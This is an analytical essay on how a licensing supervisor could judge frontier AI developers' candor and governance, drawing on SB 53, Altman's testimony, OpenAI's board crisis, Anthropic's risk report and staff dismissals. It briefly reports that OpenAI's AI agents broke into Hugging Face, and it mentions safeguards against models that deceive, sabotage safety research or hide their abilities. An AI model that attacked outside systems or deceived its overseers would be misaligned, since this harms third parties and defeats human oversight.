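SB 53 has some gaps. Its penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that broke the ban would apparently face no fine under it. Only the attorney general can sue. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, using the same high threshold of casualties or damage that limits its whistleblower protections, so a false statement about a company's ownership, or about how its chatbot treats children, would usually fall outside the ban.

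New York and Illinois have similar bans. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws, unlike the June federal draft, don't clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. If a developer put the same false sentence in a safety report, a blog post and a letter to customers, a court might have to decide whether that was one violation or three.

Other laws apply to false statements more generally, and they require different degrees of fault.

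| Law | Lowest degree of fault that can bring liability | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Carelessness | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Broadly as in California | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, for replies to the AI Office | Carelessness | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US crime of making false statements to the federal government | Deliberate falsehood or concealment | Generally five years in prison, plus a fine |
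| SEC Rule 10b-5, for statements connected with trading in securities | Recklessness, in most courts | Civil penalties and damages; prison for willful violations |
| US law on share-offering documents | Honest error, for the company itself | Investors' losses |

The European fine is by far the largest relative to the offense. At 3% of annual revenue, it would be $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The American criminal law also covers statements made to Congress in a committee investigation or review.

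Securities law matters more as developers sell shares to the public. Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Congress has given listed companies some protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic filed offering documents in 2026. In May, state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before its expected offering, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

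A licensing supervisor can apply different thresholds to different decisions. Carelessness can be enough to justify repeating a developer's tests, but refusing a license for dishonesty should require proof that the company knew the truth.

### Sam Altman's testimony about equity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI.

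Altman held no OpenAI shares directly, but he had indirect interests through investment funds. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* reports that he later disclosed that he had held, and sold, a stake through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia. His interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he had once run, was already public. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed it in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

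The fullest account of the cross-examination comes from AIChief, a small website. It reports that Altman admitted he hadn't mentioned the Y Combinator interest to the Senate, but said he thought people understood "what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Molo's question was fair, because most people who heard the answer would have concluded that Altman had no financial stake in OpenAI at all.

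A literally true answer isn't perjury, even if it misleads. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. A supervisor should expect more from a developer, because candor includes volunteering relevant facts.

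Altman's answer is best described as something between carelessness and misleading omission. He may not have thought of the stakes if they were tiny parts of large funds, but if he knew they were valuable and left them out to seem disinterested, the omission was misleading. The supervisor should find out how much the stakes were worth in 2023 and what OpenAI had published about them by the day of the hearing. The public evidence doesn't establish that he deliberately said something false, and the statement concerned his finances rather than the safety of a model.

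Molo also produced a document listing Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, The Star reports. They raise questions about conflicts of interest, but they don't make the 2023 answer false because they are not equity in OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about such conflicts on May 8, though its letter is an inquiry and not a finding.

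Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure rather than Altman's Senate testimony, and Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that his claims have been thrown out. The supervisor would therefore have Altman's admissions in court, but no ruling that he misled the Senate. Allegations that he misled OpenAI's board concern other statements and would have to be proved separately.

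### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework (Fortune, 2026). Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken SB 53.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's framework, which requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this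 ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The allegation covers both what OpenAI did and what it said. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its framework, even if the developer makes no false statement about it. OpenAI also told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". If OpenAI had broken its framework, that statement would be wrong, but it might still fall within the good-faith exception.

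Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project doubts that OpenAI can show the model lacks autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

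OpenAI has a fairly strong answer on candor. It explained in its safety report how it interpreted the rule, so critics could challenge the interpretation almost at once. Its answer on whether it followed the framework is weaker, because it wrote the ambiguous rule and clarified it only when releasing the first model that the rule might have covered. If the clarification changed the rule, a passage in a model's safety report may not have met SB 53's requirement to publish and justify material changes to a framework.

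The public evidence supports, at most, a documented allegation of carelessness. The supervisor could learn much more from the Safety Advisory Group's records. If the group had always treated autonomy as a condition for requiring the safeguards, OpenAI probably believed what it said. If staff had planned to add the safeguards and dropped them shortly before the release, OpenAI's public explanation would start to look misleading by omission. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

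### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

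On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that the evaluator METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

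METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR thought "about two" would have been a more informative description than "below two". The gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Because the threshold was two, readers needed to know that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already exceed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate was for October, so it can't by itself show that the August statement was false.

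Anthropic has several points in its favor. It acknowledged growing uncertainty in the public report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also gave METR the private version and let it publish its criticism, which a company trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. The speed of research is also hard to measure. METR's staff said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This makes an honest mistake more believable, but it doesn't explain the missing sentence, because Anthropic had already written down its doubt.

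The August statement looks like a mild case of misleading omission. It would be milder still if the public version marked the omitted sentence as a redaction, because readers would have known that something was missing. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction permit. The good-faith exception might protect Anthropic even if the ban covers the statement.

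Openly withholding evidence is different from misleading people about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. On December 4, White, an Anthropic executive, told the chair of a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted assessment, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers go faster, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. A licensing supervisor should have the power to demand the redacted and unredacted versions of such a report and compare them.

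Anthropic's public position also changed quickly. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in its offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The supervisor would want to know when Anthropic formed those expectations, because the framework counts expected as well as observed progress.

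### A regulator's finding against Facebook

These three disputes have produced no finding of dishonesty. A firmer example, though unrelated to AI safety, comes from Facebook, now the AI developer Meta. When Facebook sought the European Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles.

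In May 2017 the Commission found that such matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The Commission found the company at least negligent and fined it €110 million, after taking into account its admission of the infringement and its cooperation. The merger approval stood because the Commission had considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts.

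That finding establishes carelessness but leaves open whether anyone lied. A frontier license supervisor should take it seriously because Facebook gave the false information to a regulator whose approval it wanted. But the events are more than a decade old, so the supervisor should also look at how accurately Meta has answered regulators since then.

### Giving credit for correction

Punishing false statements severely can discourage companies from correcting them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Any claim during those months that the safeguard was complete would have been wrong. Without the disclosure, outsiders might never have found out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited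 the company with revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

Suppose a company discovers that it once gave the supervisor a false test result. If somebody else finds out, the company will lose 10 points on its record, and there is a 20% chance of that. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected penalty of 0.20 × 10 = 2 points. On expected points alone, the company should confess only if the penalty for confessing is less than 2 points, which means a discount of more than 80%. If better inspections raise the chance of discovery to 50%, any discount above 50% is enough. The supervisor can therefore encourage companies to correct false statements by inspecting more as well as by offering a larger discount.

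Regulators can reduce the penalty for confession without making companies careless. If the penalty after confession is 1.9 points, a company that plans to confess expects to lose almost as much for a false statement as one that plans to keep quiet, so it has nearly the same reason to check its facts before speaking. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a similar argument about self-reporting in 1994. If confession carries no penalty, though, a company can publish a statement before checking it and confess later if it is false.

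Voluntary correction is also good evidence of candor. In the earlier example, 10% of firms would conceal material facts from the supervisor. If, again for illustration, 5% of those firms and 50% of the others would volunteer an error that nobody else was likely to find, a firm that does so has only about a 1% chance of being a concealing firm. The correction is much weaker evidence of competence, so the supervisor should keep any weakness in the firm's controls on the record until the firm fixes it.

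The timing of a disclosure affects how much credit a company deserves for it. KQED reports that in July 2026, days after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. If Hugging Face hadn't yet traced the attack to OpenAI, then OpenAI volunteered the most important fact. If OpenAI was about to be named anyway, the disclosure is weak evidence of candor. The supervisor should ask when OpenAI first knew about the attack and whether anyone had contacted it before it disclosed.

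SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more. The size of a penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but the law doesn't specify how much a prompt correction reduces it. Executives might respond by saying less about catastrophic risk in interviews, where the law doesn't require them to discuss it. The subject is harder to avoid in writing, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

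A licensing law could set out in advance how much credit a developer gets for correcting a statement. The developer might get most of the available credit if it made the correction within 15 days of discovering the error, before anyone had asked about it, and told everyone who had received the original. It should leave the old wording visible beside the new. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed.

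Deliberate falsehoods need a different rule. A developer that lied about a failed test in January and confessed in July may have earned six months of revenue from a model it should not have released. Some credit for confessing is still sensible, because without it the developer might keep lying. But the supervisor should independently verify the developer's other results and find out who approved the lie before relying on the developer's reports again.

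## Governance crises and the treatment of internal critics

A developer is less likely to mislead officials if someone inside it can find out what the executives are doing and overrule them. Directors formally hold that power, and safety staff can help by telling them about problems. When either group publicly falls out with management, the regulator has to decide what the dispute means for the company's record. It should ask who had the power to stop management, whether those people had accurate information, whether they acted on it, and what the company changed afterwards.

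A crisis can show that a control worked or that it failed. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model before staff finish testing it. The board refuses, and the chief executive resigns. The company looks chaotic for a week, although the board did what a licensing authority would want. If investors instead force the directors out and the release goes ahead, the control has failed, but the first headlines might be similar. A company whose directors are all friends of the founder has the weakest controls, but its record may look clean because nobody objects and so no crisis occurs.

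### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. On November 17, four of the board's members removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) said the board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and this made it harder for the board to do its job.

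More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Within five days the directors agreed to bring him back. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, all but one of the original directors lost their seats.

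The directors had all the formal power they needed, but they could not use it without losing most of the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever voted for the removal, then signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and later testified that he signed it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. A supervisor that had read only OpenAI's bylaws would have overestimated the board's power. Supervisors should also ask what staff and investors would do if the directors used their powers, and whether the company could survive it.

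### What the directors knew

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, and that the board acted on a pattern of behavior rather than a single event. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

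Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described because it hadn't occurred to him. He called the board's process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

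One allegation in the memo bears directly on a frontier license. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, another executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and at the deposition he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. He was assuming that the allegation was true. A supervisor should be able to learn from OpenAI's review records whether and when the review took place.

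Toner had given more detail in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Board papers and emails could confirm or refute most of this.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board put two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, in charge of a review, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

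WilmerHale found that the directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

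Some of these findings are narrower than they appear. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons, which confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but not that they were right. Conduct can also be seriously misleading without obliging a board to dismiss anyone. And a board can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms it about safety procedures, even if it has no complaint about the safety of a particular product. So Toner's account and the published findings could both be true.

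The summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, so it left out the evidence that would settle the matter. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But he and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI was WilmerHale's client. These ties don't make the review unreliable, but a supervisor should ask for the full report and the firm's interview notes before giving it much weight. If OpenAI objects that these are legally privileged, the supervisor could ask for the underlying documents.

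### Four witnesses and no finding

The Mendocino Voice reports that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified at the trial that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived people. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said she was concerned that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disagreed with these accounts. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he criticized how the board had removed him, spoke of misunderstandings, and said "I was not trying to deceive the board".

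The four witnesses' accounts are not fully independent, because Murati supplied much of Sutskever's material and the directors relied on Sutskever. But each witness had also dealt with Altman directly, so each account adds some evidence. Some of the witnesses had interests of their own, though Altman had at least as much at stake. Sutskever and Murati had founded competing companies, and Altman had discussed removing Toner from the board after she published an article that criticized OpenAI.

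The court never resolved the conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours, found that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim that Altman misled the board therefore remains a documented allegation, though sworn testimony makes it one of the better supported allegations in any developer's record.

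Without deciding who told the truth, a supervisor can conclude that OpenAI's board could not enforce a decision against its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. If the directors were right about Altman, they identified a problem but failed to correct it. If they were wrong, they used their power to stop management without checking their evidence.

OpenAI afterwards set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees, and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. A supervisor would want to know how many people have used the hotline and what happened to their reports. The House Oversight Committee has asked for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

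### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have already judged the governance of one frontier developer, OpenAI. The company wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, and its first plan would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes how former employees and outside experts urged the two officials to block the plan. After pressure from both officials, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit) under the nonprofit's control, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

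Delaware's review of OpenAI's recapitalization lasted more than a year. According to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, Attorney General Kathy Jennings examined whether profit would dilute the safety mission and whether the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly in the deal. She announced in October 2025 that she did not object (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum recording what OpenAI had told his office about the new structure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions across the two agreements, though some of the main ones are easier to check than others.

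| Condition | How a supervisor could check it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the corporation's directors | Read the bylaws and the appointment records |
| Directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security | Compare board papers with the decisions; motives will be hard to prove |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | Find out what the committee sees before each release, and whether it has ever delayed one |
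| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors do not sit on the corporation's board | Compare the two lists of directors |

These conditions resemble the commitments that banks make to the Federal Reserve. OpenAI gave them in writing to officials whose consent it wanted, so breaking them would be more serious than breaking a promise in a blog post. A supervisor could easily start by checking whether OpenAI met the October 2026 deadline for the separate directors.

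A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, but the outcome of that attempt supports his suspicion. The conditions give the nonprofit formal powers that the old board already had, and they don't change what would happen if most of the staff again threatened to leave.

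The attorneys general had this influence because state law lets them protect charitable assets, and a charity controlled OpenAI. They would have no similar influence over Google, Meta or xAI. They have promised to keep watching OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain has listed indicators for the public to follow. But neither office specializes in supervising AI, and deciding not to oppose a restructuring is very different from certifying that a company is fit to train frontier models.

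### Agreements that bought silence

A supervisor should assess retaliation separately from boardroom conflict. Retaliation can happen at a company with an excellent board, and it can be wrong even if the critic was mistaken about the danger. It also reduces the evidence available to the supervisor, because other employees who see it keep their own concerns to themselves.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

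Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those passages, so the public evidence fits carelessness as well as a false denial. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise, unless it was mutual.

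The withdrawal is a real remedy, and a supervisor can check it by asking for the release letters. But it can't recover what people would have said earlier, so the lack of public criticism from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to criticize. In June 2024, current and former employees warned of a "reckless" race for dominance, and the legislators Warren and Trahan cited the warning in a letter to Altman.

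A July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so. If a supervisor confirmed the allegation, it should count far more than a ban on talking to journalists, because the company would have interfered with regulators' sources of information.

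### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not describe the information. Eight days later it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

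The researchers' account is quite different. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

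Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because they disliked what METR learned. A supervisor could test this by reading the policy, the messages and the investigation file. It should also check whether OpenAI had approved a way of sharing material with METR and how it had treated other employees who made similar mistakes. METR could say whether it received anything it shouldn't have and whether its access changed afterwards.

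In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the document was harmless and that he had previously annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal. The supervisor should examine both files together, although two disputed cases don't prove a pattern.

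Developers need confidentiality rules because a careless message to an evaluator could expose a security weakness or a customer's data. A regulator that treated every dismissal of a safety researcher as retaliation would make those rules unenforceable. Still, the dispute is worrying because outside evaluators depend on staff who feel able to answer their questions. The whistleblower protections in California's law cover reports to officials and certain colleagues, so they might not apply to conversations with METR. A dismissal over such a conversation could therefore be lawful and still damage the oversight that a license would depend on.

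### Comparable episodes at other developers

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, left after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take employees' names off it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Two months later it dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Google's chief executive apologized that Gebru's departure had led some employees to doubt their place there, and the company changed its procedures for reviewing research. These events are old enough to deserve little weight unless something similar has happened since.

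Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreement and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Meta enforced such a term in March 2025, when it obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate. Meta called the book false and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior.

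xAI lost a check on its management without any public dispute. CNBC reported in 2025 that by May 2024 the company had given up its status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to a public purpose, without announcing the change. Dropping the status was lawful and may have changed little in practice, but a supervisor that looked only for public crises would miss it.

OpenAI's disputes are better documented than most, partly because its executives testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. To avoid penalizing OpenAI for having a fuller record, a supervisor should ask every applicant for the same material, including all versions of its exit agreements, the files on safety staff who left involuntarily, and records of any occasion when directors overruled management or tried to.

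Job titles and organization charts are less useful evidence. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among other groups. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that leaders in each area reported to its head of safety. Whether the change weakened oversight depends on whether the people doing this work can still delay a release.

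### When nobody broke the law

Boards quarrel with chief executives, and companies dismiss difficult employees, for reasons unrelated to safety. If a supervisor gave every such dispute much weight, it would spend its time judging employment cases, and companies might keep incompetent staff to protect their licenses. But the supervisor should not wait until a company breaks the law or causes harm either, because the license exists to prevent rare and very serious harm, and people inside the company may be the only ones who foresee it.

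The supervisor can manage this by giving little weight to the dispute itself and much more to what its investigation finds. Suppose again that 10% of firms would conceal material safety facts, and that 30% of those firms and 20% of the others have had a public dispute over dismissing a safety researcher. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The dispute alone raises the probability that a firm would conceal such facts from 10% to only about 14%.

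The rows can be divided by cause. Among the concealing firms, the 30% consists of 20% that dismissed someone for giving an evaluator accurate information and 10% that dismissed someone for real misconduct. Among the other firms, the figures are 1% and 19%. The probability of concealment rises to about 69% if the supervisor establishes that the firm punished accurate disclosure, and falls to between 5% and 6% if it establishes real misconduct by the employee.

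An investigation may not settle the cause, especially if the firm had more than one motive. In that case, the estimate should stay near 14%. That might justify private interviews with the remaining safety staff, but it is weak evidence against the company. The interviews should continue while the license is in force, since employees who say nothing in the month after a dismissal may be more willing to talk a year later.

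## Weighing the record and choosing an outcome

After its investigations, the supervisor may have a dozen incidents on file, from a late report to a false answer. It then has to decide how much they matter as a whole and what to do about the license. It can refuse the license, but regulators of taxis, casinos and banks have used several other options when the company was large and many people relied on it.

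### Seven questions for each incident

The supervisor can ask the same questions about every incident:

1. Proved: is it more likely than not that this happened?
2. Attributable: does the conduct count as the company's own?
3. Relevant: does it bear on a duty that comes with the license?
4. Serious: how much harm or risk did it cause, and did anyone act deliberately?
5. Repeated: has the company done something similar before, for a separate reason?
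6. Recent: how long ago did it happen?
7. Remedied: has the company removed the cause, and has an outsider checked?

An incident doesn't count if the evidence doesn't prove it, if it isn't the company's conduct, or if it has nothing to do with the license. The other four questions are matters of degree. A serious incident from eight years ago may count for less than a moderate one from last spring, especially if the company has since fixed the cause.

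Taking the questions in this order prevents some common mistakes. If officials start with seriousness, they may overrate weak evidence because the accusation is grave. If they start with remediation, meaning what a company has done to repair past misconduct and prevent a repeat, an impressive reform program may lead them to treat the original conduct as trivial. They also need to know what went wrong before they can judge whether the company has fixed it.

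The *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* of Britain's Gambling Commission distinguishes an applicant's integrity, which includes its willingness to comply with its duties, from its competence, which includes its ability to comply. This distinction helps here because a developer that was unwilling to comply probably needs different people in charge, while one that was unable to comply may need only better systems and more staff.

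Points help predict how companies will respond to a rule, as in the earlier example about promises, but adding them up is a poor way to decide whether to grant a license. Five late reports might count the same as one deliberate lie about a test, even though late reports call for better planning and a lie means that someone else has to check everything the company reports.

### Automatic bars, presumptions and open discretion

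A licensing law could attach an automatic consequence to certain findings, such as a three-year bar on a developer convicted of lying to a federal agency. Companies would know the consequences in advance, and officials would find it hard to do favors. But the bar would exclude a company even if it had since replaced everyone involved, and it would not apply to one that had lied just as badly but was never prosecuted. It would also give companies a strong reason to settle on terms that avoided a conviction.

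Open discretion avoids those errors because the supervisor can consider everything, as the FCA can under its suitability guidance. But applicants can't predict the result, and two officials may treat similar companies differently. When the Gambling Commission consulted on its criteria, some respondents complained that the wording gave it unfettered discretion. The commission refused to define its terms further, though it said it would give specific examples to any applicant whose willingness to comply was in doubt.

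Under a rebuttable presumption, certain proven conduct leads to refusal unless the applicant can show why it shouldn't. The supervisor can consider unusual facts without having to decide each case from scratch. But this approach favors rich applicants, who can afford more lawyers and consultants to rebut the presumption.

American securities law has a similar system, and the results are not reassuring. A company subject to certain fraud-related orders loses some shortcuts for raising money, such as selling securities privately with less disclosure. Velikonja (2019) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja* that the triggers are deliberately too broad, because many violators will reoffend but nobody knows which ones. The SEC can therefore waive the bar for good cause. Under SEC staff guidance, the company must show good cause, and its burden is significantly heavier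 after a criminal conviction or an intentional violation in the sale of securities.

Velikonja, a law professor at Georgetown, found that almost 82% of the waivers granted between July 2003 and December 2014 went to large financial firms, meaning brokers and advisers with more than 1,000 employees that belonged to public companies. These firms made up fewer than 4% of the defendants in SEC cases. Knight replied that the figure means little unless we know how many waivers each kind of firm requested. Knight also cited Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair at the time, who said the agency had approved only about half of the requests for two types of waiver over the previous year and a half.

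Knight is right that comparing 82% with 4% is unfair to the SEC, since many small defendants may never have applied. But Velikonja found that financial subsidiaries of public companies almost always received a waiver when they were disqualified, which a difference in the number of requests can't explain. The gap could still have an innocent explanation if large firms were safer. Velikonja calls the evidence on that mixed and notes that waiver orders gave too little detail to show how closely staff had looked at the risk.

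One factor SEC staff consider is the harm that refusing a waiver would do to the company or to third parties. Velikonja considers this factor the most problematic. In 2009 Bank of America insisted that it couldn't operate without a waiver and refused to settle a case until it was sure of getting one, and the SEC gave in. In October 2014 the bank lost the same privilege, a fast route for selling securities to the public, and came to no harm. A large AI developer would probably make similar predictions about its license. The supervisor should ask for evidence of harm to customers and ignore the developer's lost business, which competitors can usually take over.

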